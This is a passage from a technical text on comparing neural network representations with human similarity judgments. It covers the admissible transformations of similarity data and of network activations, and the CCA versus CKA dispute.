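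Ranks can produce a map with definite proportions because each new item brings more inequalities. On a line with A at 0, C at 1 and B between them, B lies below 1/2 if people find A and B more similar than B and C. Suppose a fourth item, D, is added between B and C, and the gap from A to B is smaller than the gap from B to D, which is smaller than the gap from D to C. B must then lie below 1/3, although nobody has judged A, B and C any more precisely. The thirty animals of Caramazza and colleagues have 435 pairs, and so up to 94,395 comparisons between pairs. A four-dimensional map of them has 120 coordinates, and 11 of its degrees of freedom correspond to shifting, rotating and scaling the whole map.

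Those 11 always remain, because shifting, rotating, reflecting or uniformly rescaling a map preserves the order of its distances. Kleindessner and von Luxburg proved in 2014 that, under suitable conditions, this is the only freedom left as the items fill the space more densely. With a finite set, individual points can also move slightly without changing the order. Luce and Suppes note that the possible numerical representations of a finite structure of differences generally have no simple mathematical description. The order of distances therefore determines a map, at best, up to shift, rotation, reflection and scale.

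Whether rotation is admissible depends on the kind of distance. For the square of four animals, city-block distance, which adds the differences along each axis, gives 2 for the sides and 4 for the diagonals, the same order as ordinary distance. But if the square turns by 45 degrees, all six city-block distances become 2.83. Rotation is therefore admissible under ordinary distance but not under city-block distance, and these six judgments are not enough to determine which distance is correct. *Cognitive Geometry* compares a wider set of models, two kinds of space and two kinds of tree, and concludes that similarity data may not always reveal which is the true one.

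### Conditions for a distance model

A distance must satisfy three axioms. Every item is at distance zero from itself and no closer to anything else, the distance from $a$ to $b$ equals the distance from $b$ to $a$, and a detour is never shorter than the direct route:

$$d(a,b) + d(b,c) \ge d(a,c).$$

Tversky (1977), in *Features of Similarity*, doubted all three as descriptions of human judgment. His example against the last one, the triangle inequality, is that Jamaica is similar to Cuba (they are neighbours) and Cuba to Russia (they were political allies), but Jamaica and Russia are not similar at all. He acknowledged that ordinal or even interval data cannot readily refute the inequality. Suppose people rate the three dissimilarities at 2, 3 and 9. The inequality fails because $2 + 3 < 9$. But adding 5 to every rating, which an interval scale allows, gives 7, 8 and 14, and the inequality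 holds because $7 + 8 > 14$. A large enough constant always has this effect, because it is added twice on the left side and only once on the right.

The axioms are also weak. A "distance" of 1 between any two different items satisfies them all. A spatial map requires more, and Beals, Krantz and Tversky worked out the further conditions in 1968. A dimensional model of the usual kind has the form

$$\delta(a,b) = F\big(\varphi_1(|a_1 - b_1|) + \dots + \varphi_p(|a_p - b_p|)\big),$$

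where $a_k$ is the value of item $a$ on dimension $k$ and all the functions are increasing. Ordinary distance squares the differences and takes the root of the sum.

This formula rests on two assumptions, and people's rankings can contradict both. Intradimensional subtractivity means that each dimension contributes to dissimilarity only through the size of the difference on that dimension. Among three equally dangerous animals, the smallest and largest must therefore seem more different than the smallest and the middle one. Interdimensional additivity means that these contributions add up. If two pairs of animals differ equally in danger, the pair that differs more in size must seem more dissimilar, however large their shared difference in danger is. Distances in the full geometric sense also require that between any two items there are others such that the distances along the way add up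 exactly. No finite set of objects can establish this.

These tests are practical when an experimenter controls the dimensions, as with rectangles of varying height and width. They are much harder to run on photographs of everyday objects, where nobody knows the dimensions in advance, although symmetry is easier to check.

### Asymmetric judgments

Tversky used 21 pairs of countries in which one was more prominent than the other. When 69 people chose between two phrases, 66 preferred "North Korea is similar to Red China" and 3 preferred the reverse. Two other groups of 77 rated similarity on a 20-point scale, with the countries in opposite orders. On average, they rated the less prominent country as more similar to the prominent one than the other way round.

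A perceptual experiment found the same pattern as those ratings, which a preference for certain phrases could have influenced. Tversky and Yoav Cohen briefly showed 32 people pairs of block letters and asked whether they were the same. One letter in each pair was a standard that participants knew in advance. Participants wrongly answered "same" in 17.1% of trials when the standard contained the other letter, as E contains F, and in 12.4% when the other letter contained the standard.

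Tversky explained this with a model in which similarity depends on features instead of coordinates:

$$S(a,b) = \theta f(A \cap B) - \alpha f(A - B) - \beta f(B - A).$$

$A$ and $B$ are the sets of features of the two items, and $f$ measures how salient a set is. Shared features raise the similarity, and features that only one item has lower it. If people focus on the item they are asked about, $\alpha$ is larger than $\beta$, and an item with few features of its own is more similar to an item with many than the other way round. When people are asked how similar two things are to each other, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ should be equal and the asymmetry should vanish. Tversky therefore thought that symmetry held in many contexts and was a useful approximation in many others.

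A score based on distances, such as RSA, may therefore be unable to capture part of the human data. A distance computed from activations is the same in both directions, so the closest it can come to the letter data is the average of the two rates, 14.75%. A perfect score would show agreement only with symmetrised judgments. Researchers who collect judgments of each pair in only one order, or average the two orders before analysis, cannot detect the asymmetry.

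### Odd-one-out choices

When people pick the odd one out of three objects, the question has no direction, so asymmetries of this kind cannot show up. Someone who picks the tiger from mouse, wasp and tiger has judged mouse and wasp to be the most similar pair. Applying any increasing function to the similarities would leave that choice unchanged.

Choice frequencies carry more information than single choices, provided one accepts a model of how people choose. The best-known model for the THINGS objects is sparse positive similarity embedding (SPoSE), which comes from *Revealing interpretable object representations from human behavior*. It gives each object $i$ a row of coordinates $x_i$ and takes the dot product $S_{ij} = x_i \cdot x_j$ as the similarity of two objects. The probability that people keep $i$ and $j$ together, leaving $k$ as the odd one out, is

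$$p_{ij} = \frac{e^{S_{ij}}}{e^{S_{ij}} + e^{S_{ik}} + e^{S_{jk}}}.$$

VICE, short for variational interpretable concept embeddings, uses the same formula but also estimates how uncertain each coordinate is. Dividing one probability by another and taking logarithms gives

$$\log \frac{p_{ij}}{p_{ik}} = S_{ij} - S_{ik}.$$

The probabilities therefore fix the differences between similarities, and the only admissible change to the table is adding the same constant to every entry. The unit is also fixed, unless the formula includes a parameter for how random people's choices are, as in *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation* (Avitan and Golan, 2025).

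Rotating the coordinates is admissible. Writing $Q$ for the rotation, $(XQ)(XQ)^{\top} = XQQ^{\top}X^{\top} = XX^{\top}$, so every dot product stays the same. Shifting them by a vector $b$ is not, because it adds $b \cdot (x_j - x_k)$ to the difference between $S_{ij}$ and $S_{ik}$. The four animals show how much this can matter. Adding 1 to every size and danger value moves the square without changing any distance, but the predicted choices for mouse, wasp and tiger become very different:

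| Pair kept together | Dot product | Probability | Dot product after the shift | Probability after the shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mouse and wasp | 0 | 0.47 | 0 | 0.02 |
| Mouse and tiger | −2 | 0.06 | 0 | 0.02 |
| Wasp and tiger | 0 | 0.47 | 4 | 0.96 |

After the shift, the mouse has zeros for both features, so it shares no features with any animal. When coordinates are 0 and 1, a dot product counts shared features, as Tversky's formula does with $\alpha = \beta = 0$.

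Studdiford and colleagues compared human coordinates from SPoSE with each language model's coordinates, using a Procrustes analysis that allows shifts as well as rotations and rescaling. This analysis would treat the original square and the shifted one as identical. That is correct for a claim about distances, but the analysis has excess invariance for a claim about the choices that the human coordinates predict.

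### How the axes become fixed

SPoSE and VICE produce dimensions that researchers name and interpret one by one, which seems to conflict with the freedom to rotate. The explanation is that both methods impose further requirements on the coordinates. SPoSE finds the non-negative matrix $X$ that minimises

$$-\log p(\text{choices} \mid X) + \lambda \sum_{i,j} |X_{ij}|.$$

A rotation leaves the first term unchanged because the predicted choices stay the same. But it may make some coordinates negative, which is forbidden, and it changes the second term, which favours coordinates close to zero. For example, the coordinates of an object at (1, 0) sum to 1. Rotating the object by 45 degrees moves it to (0.71, 0.71), and the sum rises to 1.41.

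Non-negativity alone is sometimes enough to fix the dimensions up to reordering. Suppose that for each dimension there is one object with a positive value on that dimension and zeros elsewhere. These objects are at right angles to each other and remain so after any rotation. Two non-negative vectors can be at right angles only if they are never both positive on the same dimension, so with as many objects as dimensions, each object must still have exactly one positive value after the rotation. The only possible change is therefore a reordering of the dimensions. If the only objects are at (2, 1) and (1, 2), however, the axes can turn by up to about 26 degrees either way before a coordinate becomes negative, and sparsity is needed to choose among these positions.

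The original SPoSE study of THINGS derived 49 dimensions from 1.46 million choices. According to *How the mind sees the world*, around 5,000 people made these choices, which covered only 0.14% of all possible triplets. Hebart, Contier and colleagues (2023), in *THINGS-data, a multimodal collection of large-scale datasets for investigating object representations*, extended the collection to 4.70 million choices, still less than half a percent of the 1.06 billion possible triplets. They ran SPoSE from 72 random starting points, kept the most reliable result and obtained 66 dimensions. Some of the new dimensions, such as the separate ones for "plant-related" and "green", were parts of old dimensions.

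To see whether the dimensions are reproducible, Muttenthaler and colleagues ran VICE and SPoSE from 20 random starting points on each of three collections. They matched every dimension with its closest counterpart in the other runs and counted it as reproducible if the correlation exceeded 0.8:

| Items | VICE: mean number of dimensions | VICE: reproducible | SPoSE: mean number of dimensions | SPoSE: reproducible |
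|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,854 THINGS objects | 44 | 87% | 52 | 81% |
| 2,372 adjectives | 21 | 77% | 22 | 72% |
| 36 foods | 5 | 87% | 16 | 63% |

On the THINGS objects, the two methods predicted held-out choices about equally well (63.8% and 63.7% accuracy), so the choices do not determine how many dimensions there are. The similarities seem more stable than the number of dimensions. In *Perceptual dimensions of wood materials*, the five best VICE models had between five and nine dimensions, yet the best model's similarity table correlated with those of the next four at 0.92 on average.

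The dimensions are also easy to name. People shown the original object dimensions gave them coherent labels, such as "animate", "tool" or "made of metal". In *Revealing Key Dimensions Underlying the Recognition of Dynamic Human Actions*, 21 new participants rated 20 videos on 28 SPoSE dimensions, each illustrated only by example videos. Similarities computed from these ratings correlated with the model's at 0.78. This is good evidence that people can use the dimensions once they have been shown them, but weaker evidence that people were already using them to judge similarity. Reproducibility across starting points doesn't add much, since every run was fitted to the same choices with the same bias toward sparse coordinates. A more direct test would be to rotate the dimensions and see whether people find the new ones harder to name.

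### The limit set by the human data

Suppose two maps of the THINGS objects differ by a rotation and predict exactly the same choices. They describe those choices equally well, so a claim that is true of only one of the maps, such as "unit 12 matches the third human dimension", is not a meaningful claim about the choices, however important unit 12 is inside the network. In general, no score can meaningfully measure more structure than people's judgments determine.

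The argument is sound, but it applies to a particular set of data rather than to human concepts themselves. People can rate animals for size and danger as well as judge how similar they are. Once a researcher has both kinds of data, a rotation that preserves all the distances but no longer fits the ratings is inadmissible. The combined data can therefore support claims about axes that neither kind supports alone. This assumes that the two tasks draw on the same knowledge. In *What does perceived similarity measure?*, Hebart, Styrnal and colleagues compared eight similarity tasks because little was known about whether they measure the same thing.

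The limit also depends on the rule people are assumed to use when they choose. If they compared distances instead of dot products, shifting the map would be admissible. The only evidence the choices can provide for one rule over the other is a better fit, and the other rule may fit equally well with a more flexible set of coordinates.

Disagreement between people is a more serious difficulty. Hebart and colleagues estimated that the best possible model would predict only about 68% of individual THINGS choices, because different people answer the same triplet differently. When one person answered the same triplet twice, the answers matched 86% of the time. This probably overstates how consistent people are, since the repeat came after only 16 to 20 other triplets and they may have remembered their answers. But if much of the gap between 68% and 86% is real, many disagreements come from stable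 differences between people rather than carelessness.

Pooling such people can produce data that no map fits. Suppose three people rank three pairs of fruit from most to least similar:

| Person | Most similar | Next | Least similar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | Lemon and orange | Lemon and banana | Orange and banana |
| Ben | Lemon and banana | Orange and banana | Lemon and orange |
| Carla | Orange and banana | Lemon and orange | Lemon and banana |

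Each person's ranking is consistent, but a majority judges lemon and orange more similar than lemon and banana, another majority judges lemon and banana more similar than orange and banana, and a third judges orange and banana more similar than lemon and orange. The group's order is circular, so no numbers assigned to the pairs can represent it. In an odd-one-out task, each of the three people would pick a different fruit, and SPoSE would infer that all three pairs are equally similar, which none of them believes.

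Muttenthaler and colleagues acknowledge that VICE assumes all participants share one mental representation, and that a chef might classify foods differently from other people. Tucker and Messick (1963), in *An Individual Differences Model for Multidimensional Scaling*, proposed the alternative of using separate maps for groups of people with different viewpoints. Each map then has its own admissible rotations. A network can agree closely with one group while disagreeing with another, and a single score against the pooled map would hide this difference.

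## Changes of coordinates that leave a network's function unchanged

Activations come from a trained network, not human judgments, so their admissible transformations must be determined differently. One argument for deriving them from the network's weights has two premises. The first is that a hidden layer's coordinates can change without changing any output. The second is that anything that can change in this way is a convention, like the choice between Celsius and Fahrenheit. If both are true, a score meant to describe what a network computes must ignore such changes.

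Simple algebra supports the first premise, although the architecture determines which changes are possible. The second premise is harder to defend.

### Undoing a change in the next layer

Suppose a layer gives an input the activations $h$, written as a column of numbers, and the network multiplies them by a weight matrix $W$ to get its output. For any invertible matrix $D$, replace both:

$$h' = Dh, \qquad W' = WD^{-1}.$$

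The output stays the same, because $W'h' = WD^{-1}Dh = Wh$. This change maps the whole matrix of activations $X$ to $XD^{\top}$, which is an invertible linear transformation.

Imagine a network that represents the four animals by size and danger, and adds the two numbers to get a threat level. Tripling the danger coordinate and dividing its readout weight by three changes the activations but not the output:

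| Animal | Activations | New activations | Threat level, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mouse | (−1, −1) | (−1, −3) | −2 |
| Wasp | (−1, 1) | (−1, 3) | 0 |
| Cow | (1, −1) | (1, −3) | 0 |
| Tiger | (1, 1) | (1, 3) | 2 |

The mouse was equally far from the wasp and the cow. It is now 6 away from the wasp and 2 away from the cow, and its cosine similarities to them, which were both 0, are now −0.8 and 0.8 respectively. If the human data match the original square, the RSA score computed with ordinary correlation falls from 1.00 to 0.56. A linear probe could still recover size and danger perfectly.

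An earlier statement of the problem concerns recommender systems, which often predict a user's interest in an item from the dot product of a user vector and an item vector. Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024), in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, point out that stretching the item coordinates and shrinking the user coordinates to match leaves every prediction the same. One common training objective penalises only the product of the user and item matrices, so all these solutions are equally good under it. In the special case with as many dimensions as items, one of them makes the cosine similarity between any two different items exactly zero. A second objective penalises the two matrices separately and allows only rotations, which don't affect cosines. This makes the similarities reproducible, but Steck and colleagues leave open whether they are the best ones semantically.

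Cain (2026), in *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces*, inserted a matrix $D$ after a hidden layer in two small image-classification networks and $D^{-1}$ into the classifier that follows. All predictions stayed the same, and the raw outputs changed by only about 0.00001, which is rounding error.

| Images | Mean change in cosine similarity | Overlap between lists of ten nearest neighbours |
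|---|---|---|
| Digits (handwritten numerals) | 0.13 | 0.72 |
| CIFAR-10 (animals and vehicles) | 0.05 | 0.72 |

The overlap is the number of neighbours on both lists divided by the number on at least one list. A value of 0.72 therefore means that about eight of the ten neighbours stayed the same, so the share that changed is below the 28% Cain reports. The size of the effect also depends on the choice of $D$. When $D$ was a rotation, cosines did not change. When it stretched some directions twenty times as much as others, more than a third of the CIFAR-10 images got a new nearest neighbour. The experiment shows that cosines can change while the function stays fixed, but not how much they vary between networks that people train in practice.

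### What the architecture allows

Inserting $D$ adds a step to the network. Without that step, the layer itself would have to produce the new activations, and often it can't. For example, ReLU units replace negative numbers with zero, so their activations are never negative, but rotating those activations can produce negative values.

Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, therefore define an "architectural floor". A claim about a model must survive every change that the architecture can absorb at the point where the researcher reads the activations. Researchers can choose to ignore more than that, but not less. The floor varies from place to place, even within one network:

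| Where the researcher reads the activations | Changes that the weights can absorb | What always survives |
|---|---|---|
| Before a purely linear readout | Any invertible linear transformation | Whatever a linear formula can read |
| Queries or keys in attention | Any invertible linear transformation, offset on the other side | Dot products between queries and keys |
| ReLU units | Reordering units and multiplying each by its own positive number | Each unit's pattern of activity, apart from scale |
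| Residual stream with RMSNorm | Rotations and reflections | Distances and angles |
| Residual stream with LayerNorm | Rotations and reflections that preserve the mean | Distances, angles and each input's mean activation |

For a ReLU unit, multiplying the incoming weights by a positive number $\alpha$ multiplies its activation by $\alpha$, and dividing the outgoing weights by $\alpha$ cancels this. A negative factor doesn't work, because a unit that was active would output zero. Mixing units doesn't work either. If two units receive 3 and −2, their activations are 3 and 0, which add up to 3, but a single unit that received the sum of their inputs would have an activation of 1.

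In transformers, the architecture of most language models, each layer reads from and adds to a running list of numbers called the residual stream. A normalisation step usually comes before each reading. One such step, RMSNorm, divides the numbers by their root mean square. Rotating the residual stream doesn't change the root mean square, so the surrounding weights can be adjusted to compensate for any rotation, once RMSNorm's own scaling factors have been merged into them. Stretching the coordinates by unequal amounts would change the root mean square by a factor that depends on the input, and no fixed set of weights could correct for that.

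LayerNorm also subtracts the mean first, so most rotations would change the network's function. Subtracting the mean turns (3, 3) into (0, 0). A 45-degree rotation takes (3, 3) to (0, 4.24), and subtracting the mean then leaves (−2.12, 2.12), so information that the network used to discard would reach the next layer. Only rotations that leave the direction (1, 1, …, 1) unchanged avoid this.

Attention, the part of a transformer that moves information between words, relies on dot products between vectors called queries and keys. Multiplying all queries by $\Lambda$ and all keys by $\Lambda^{-\top}$ leaves these dot products unchanged, but it can change the angle between two keys to almost any value. Yao and colleagues give the example of KeyDiff, which saves memory by discarding some of a model's stored keys according to their cosine similarity. KeyDiff could discard the keys for different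 words in two versions of a model that have identical outputs. A common way of encoding word order in the queries and keys reduces this freedom but doesn't remove it.

The same agreement score can therefore be acceptable at one point in a network and not at another. RSA and CKA change when ReLU units are rescaled unequally, so they fail the minimum requirement there, but they meet it in the residual stream. Matching single units to concepts meets the requirement at ReLU units, because rescaling a unit changes neither its correlation with a concept nor an F1 score based only on whether the unit is on. It fails in the residual stream, where a rotation can mix any unit with the others, unless something else in training or use privileges the original axes. A score that meets the requirement in both places must be invariant to rotations and to separate rescaling of each unit, and therefore, as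 Kornblith and colleagues observed, to every invertible linear transformation.

Even that does not cover every change that leaves the outputs the same. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, describe adding a ReLU unit with arbitrary incoming weights and outgoing weights of zero. The unit has no effect on later layers, but it can change the distances between the representations of inputs and give CCA new directions to correlate. If a measure had to be invariant to every change that preserves the outputs, CCA would be ruled out too, along with any other score that treats all the units in a layer alike.

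### When the coordinates change the verdict

Too little invariance can affect practical decisions as well as scores. Karasan (2026), in *Representation Measurements Under Function-Preserving Reparameterizations*, examines a method for judging whether a passage contains the evidence needed to answer a question. It finds the main directions in which a language model's activations vary across the passage, then measures how much of the answer's activations lie along them. If $X$ holds the activations for the passage and $Z$ those for the answer, the validity criterion is that the score $T$ must satisfy

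$$T(XR, ZR) = T(X, Z)$$

for every rotation $R$ that the architecture can absorb. This is the model-side half of the condition for a meaningful score.

The method fails this test because of how it chooses the number of directions to keep. It uses parallel analysis, which compares the variance along each direction with the variance expected by chance. To estimate the latter, it shuffles each column of $X$ separately, which keeps the values in each column but breaks the correlations between columns.

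Suppose all the inputs lie on a line and have a variance of 9 along it. If the line runs along one column, shuffling only reorders that column, so the chance level is also 9 and the method keeps no directions. A 45-degree rotation leaves the arrangement of the points unchanged, but two columns now have a variance of 4.5 each and are perfectly correlated. Shuffling breaks this correlation, so the chance level falls to not much more than 4.5 if there are many inputs, and the method keeps one direction.

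Karasan proves that a reference procedure that uses only the data in $X$ cannot meet three requirements at once: keep the exact distribution of values in every column, rotate when the data rotate, and remove the correlations between columns. Any direction can be rotated into a column, so a procedure that meets the first two requirements must keep the distribution of values along every direction. Together, those distributions determine the whole cloud of points, so the procedure can only reorder the rows, which leaves the correlations intact.

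One option is to compare the data with random Gaussian noise of the same total variance, which behaves correctly under rotation but doesn't match the data's individual columns. The proof requires every rotation to be available, so it doesn't apply to models with LayerNorm, but Karasan constructs a separate example in which parallel analysis fails for them too.

The experiments used five small language models, three collections of questions and five function-preserving rotations per model, giving 75 comparisons. In the median comparison, the rotation reversed 26% of the decisions about whether a passage contained the evidence, but rerunning the shuffles with a new random seed reversed none of 1,200 decisions. In a simplified version that only centred the columns, the variance along each main direction stayed the same apart from rounding error, but the number of directions kept changed for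 1,141 of 1,200 passages.

The original method's sensitivity to coordinates did not make it more accurate. Karasan also built two scores from inner products between inputs, which rotations do not change. Their median chances of ranking a passage with the evidence above one without it were 70% and 71%, compared with 70% for the original method.

RSA and CKA are invariant to rotation when applied to raw activations, but researchers often standardise each column of the activation matrix first. Standardising after a rotation gives a different result from standardising before it, so the combined procedure is no longer invariant to rotation.

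### How much the outputs determine

Invertible linear changes can leave a network's outputs alone, but this doesn't rule out other changes that do the same. For the last hidden layer, Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, prove that in many models there are none. Their theorem applies to models that compute the probability of a label or next word $y$ from an input $x$ as

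$$p(y \mid x) = \frac{e^{f(x) \cdot g(y)}}{\sum_{y'} e^{f(x) \cdot g(y')}},$$

where $f(x)$ is the last hidden representation and $g(y)$ is a vector for the label. Ordinary classifiers and GPT-style language models have this form. If two such models give identical probabilities for all inputs and labels, then $f'(x) = Af(x)$ for some invertible matrix $A$.

The proof is short. Dividing the probability of label $a$ by that of label $b$ and taking logarithms removes the denominator:

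$$\log \frac{p(a \mid x)}{p(b \mid x)} = \big(g(a) - g(b)\big) \cdot f(x).$$

The left side is the same for both models, so the right side must be too. If $f(x)$ has $d$ coordinates, we can choose $d$ pairs of labels and use the differences between their vectors as the rows of a matrix, $L$ for one model and $L'$ for the other. Then $L'f'(x) = Lf(x)$. If both matrices are invertible, $f'(x) = L'^{-1}Lf(x)$.

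The matrices can only be invertible if there are at least $d + 1$ labels. GPT-2 meets this requirement, with about 50,000 possible next tokens (words or parts of words) and far fewer coordinates. An image classifier with ten labels and 500 units in its last hidden layer does not, because its labels provide at most nine independent differences. In at least 491 dimensions, its activations can change freely, even nonlinearly, without affecting the output.

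Where the theorem applies, a score used to support claims about outputs can have too little invariance or too much. It depends on more than the output probabilities if it changes under some invertible linear transformations, and it misses differences that would show up in those probabilities if it is unchanged by every one-to-one map.

Roeder and colleagues also compared four sizes of GPT-2 on about 2,000 sentences, using a version of CCA that first discards minor directions. Across models, the last layers were more strongly correlated than three earlier layers. This fits the theorem but supports it only loosely, since models of different sizes don't produce identical probabilities. The theorem doesn't cover earlier layers.

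Trained networks almost never have exactly equal outputs, and nearly equal outputs guarantee much less than exactly equal ones. In *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) prove that the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between two models' probabilities, which is zero when the probabilities are identical, can be arbitrarily small while no linear map brings the models' representations close together.

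This can happen because KL divergence gives little weight to unlikely labels. Suppose two models see a photograph of a cat:

| Label | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Cat | 0.9989 | 0.9989 |
| Dog | 0.0010 | 0.0001 |
| Ship | 0.0001 | 0.0010 |

The KL divergence is only about 0.002, but the log ratio between dog and ship is 2.3 in one model and −2.3 in the other, and the proof by Roeder and colleagues depends on these log ratios. Nielsen and colleagues similarly rearranged a model's labels and then lengthened its label vectors, which made its predictions more confident. The divergence fell from 0.89 to 0.0001, while the mean CCA correlation between the representations never rose above 0.001.

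Two CIFAR-10 classifiers that differed only in their training run showed a similar rearrangement. One placed trucks between automobiles and ships, and the other placed them between automobiles and horses. The classifiers had almost the same test loss (1.19 and 1.18), but the mean CCA correlation between their representations was 0.55. However, their KL divergence was about 1.1, so their outputs were not nearly equal. The pair is evidence that classifiers can perform equally well with different representations, which is a weaker result than the theorem.

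Nielsen and colleagues define another distance between distributions, based on how differences in log probability vary. They prove that a small value does limit how different the representations can be. In tests on artificial data, wider networks were closer by this distance and had more similar representations. For the CIFAR-10 classifiers, though, the distance was too large for the guarantee to be informative.

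The neglected log ratios matter for comparisons with people because human similarity judgments record the same kind of fact, such as whether a cat looks more like a dog than like a ship. If a network's accuracy and KL divergence barely reflect such facts, good predictions are weak evidence that the network organises concepts as people do.

### Choosing an inner product

If a network's outputs don't determine the angles between activations, a researcher can still fix those angles with an explicit rule. Cain suggests whitening, which transforms the activations so that they are uncorrelated and vary equally in every direction. Applying an invertible linear transformation to the activations beforehand changes the whitened version only by a rotation, so the cosines between inputs stay the same. In the Digits network, the variances along the main directions ranged from about 0.015 to 36.6, and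 whitening made them all 1. A direction with almost no variation therefore gets as much weight as the one with the most, even if it contains mostly noise.

Another option is to fix the angles during training. *In Defense of Cosine Similarity* (Bouhsine, 2026) argues, in reply to Steck and colleagues, that training with all item vectors at length 1 removes the freedom to stretch the coordinates. Rescaling the vectors to length 1 after training is too late, because an arbitrary stretch may already have changed their angles.

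The advice is sound in most cases, but Bouhsine's proof wrongly assumes that an unequal stretch always changes the length of some vector. The four animals are a counterexample. Scaled to length 1, they lie at (±0.71, ±0.71). Multiplying the first coordinate by 1.22 and the second by 0.71 moves them to (±0.87, ±0.50). Every vector still has length 1, but the cosine between mouse and wasp rises from 0 to 0.5. When there are many items pointing in varied directions, no unequal stretch preserves every length.

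The causal inner product, proposed by Park, Choe and Veitch, uses meaning to choose the angles. A language model's output depends on dot products between a vector $\lambda(x)$ for the preceding text and a vector $\gamma(y)$ for each possible next token. It never depends on the angle between two texts or two tokens. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) writes the remaining freedom as

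$$\ell(x) = A^{-\top}\lambda(x), \qquad g(y) = A\big(\gamma(y) - \bar\gamma_0\big).$$

The probabilities are the same for every invertible matrix $A$ and every constant vector $\bar\gamma_0$. Subtracting the constant vector shifts the scores of all tokens by the same amount, which cancels when the model turns scores into probabilities.

Park and colleagues choose $A$ so that concepts that can vary independently have perpendicular directions. For example, if an animal can be large or small whether or not it is dangerous, the directions for size and danger should be perpendicular. This choice is more principled than using the coordinates that training happened to produce, because the reason for it doesn't depend on how the network stores its vectors.

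The size and danger directions can be perpendicular whatever their relative lengths, though, and the distances between animals depend on those lengths. Yao and colleagues summarise a different objection from Golechha and colleagues, that directions in high-dimensional spaces are often nearly perpendicular anyway and that whitening can also make them so. Perpendicular concept directions are therefore not strong evidence that the model learned to separate the concepts.

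Comparisons with people can also be circular. If a researcher chooses the inner product using human judgments about which concepts are independent, part of the agreement with those judgments results from that choice. The test has to use other human data, such as similarity ratings not used in choosing the inner product.

### Whether the remaining differences are conventions

The second premise treats all differences that don't affect the outputs as conventions. Two networks with one hidden unit each give a reason to doubt this. Both copy their input to their output, but one multiplies it by 1 twice, while the other multiplies it by 10 and then by 0.1. If we add independent random errors with a standard deviation of 0.01 to all the weights, the typical output error for an input of 1 is about 0.014 in the first network and 0.1 in the second. The second network is therefore about seven times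 as sensitive to disturbances in its weights, even though both compute the same function.

Braun and colleagues work this out for linear networks with two layers of weights, $W_1$ and $W_2$. Many pairs of matrices fit the training data equally well, with so much freedom that the hidden activations can form a picture of an elephant. Random noise in the inputs does not separate networks with the same function, because the expected damage depends only on the product $W_2W_1$. With noise in the weights, suitably scaled, the expected loss is

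$$\frac{1}{2P}\Big(\lVert H \rVert^2 + \lVert W_2 \rVert^2 + c\Big),$$

where $P$ is the number of training inputs, $H$ holds their hidden activations, $\lVert \cdot \rVert^2$ is the sum of the squared entries and $c$ does not depend on which of the equally good solutions the network uses. The networks that minimise this loss all have the same table of inner products between inputs. Their activations can differ only by a rotation or reflection, so their distances and angles are not arbitrary.

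Braun and colleagues found similar results with ReLU networks. They trained networks with 1,024 hidden units to recognise handwritten digits, then rescaled units, added useless ones or duplicated existing ones without changing any output. When they added noise to the weights, test error rose faster in the altered networks than in the originals. The effect was smaller for duplicated units than for the other changes, because the noise in the copies partly averaged out. Rounding weights to save memory disturbs them in a similar way, so the difference could matter in practice.

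The second premise therefore holds for claims about a network's function but not for every claim about the network. Claims about robustness are one exception, and claims about the course of training are another, since gradient descent can behave differently in different coordinates. A researcher who wants a score to reflect either of these should not require it to be invariant to every change that preserves the function.

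In the linear case, however, distances and angles are informative only if something, such as pressure towards small weights, has pushed the network to one of the robust solutions. Braun and colleagues found that, without that pressure, RSA scores changed unpredictably as they moved a network through solutions with the same function. Linear regression was also unreliable, because how well one representation predicted another depended mainly on the kind of solution each network used, and much less on whether their functions were the same.

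Networks can also reach the same answers by different methods. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) built 600 transformers that check whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Some sort the list first, and others look for duplicates by counting. All were at least 96% accurate. They scored similarity by how well linear maps carry one network's representations onto another's, compared across many variants of each network. The score averaged 0.43 among the sorting methods but only 0.01 between sorting and counting.

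Sorting and counting are different computations, even when they give the same outputs. Two networks with the same outputs can therefore differ by more than a convention such as the choice between Celsius and Fahrenheit. A change of coordinates that the neighbouring weights undo is a much better candidate for a convention, because the network still carries out the same steps.

One could object that training produces one particular set of weights, and that the distances inside that network are facts about it. Yao and colleagues accept this but reply that such facts are specific to those weights and that training run, and that anyone who wants to generalise must show that the geometry recurs across random seeds and training runs. Without appealing to invariance, a researcher can report that one trained network places wasps closer to mice than to tigers. To say the same of networks with that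 architecture and training data in general, the researcher would have to train several more and check whether they also do this.

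## Invertible linear transformations: the dispute between CCA and CKA

Since 2017, machine-learning researchers have disagreed about whether an agreement score should be invariant to every invertible linear transformation, including those that stretch some directions more than others. CCA is invariant to all of them. Linear CKA, its main rival since 2019, is invariant to rotations, reflections and isotropic scaling, but it changes when some directions are stretched more than others.

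### A layer as a subspace

*SVCCA* (Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues, 2017) treats each unit as a vector of its activations on all $n$ inputs, and a layer as the subspace these vectors span, which is the set of all their weighted sums. An invertible linear transformation replaces the units with weighted sums of them, and other weighted sums can restore the originals. The subspace therefore stays the same, and so does any score that compares only subspaces.

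CCA is a score of this kind. It takes the weighted sum of the columns of $X$ and the weighted sum of the columns of $Y$ that correlate most strongly, then the next-best pair that is uncorrelated with the first, and so on:

$$\rho_i = \max_{w_i,\,v_i} \operatorname{corr}(Xw_i,\, Yv_i).$$

If the narrower matrix has $p$ columns, there are $p$ of these canonical correlations. The score is usually their mean or the mean of their squares:

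$$\bar\rho_{\text{CCA}} = \frac{1}{p}\sum_{i=1}^{p}\rho_i, \qquad R^2_{\text{CCA}} = \frac{1}{p}\sum_{i=1}^{p}\rho_i^2.$$

Suppose a network has one unit for size plus danger and another for size minus danger. Adding the two units gives size and subtracting them gives danger, apart from a factor of 2, so both canonical correlations with the human table are 1.

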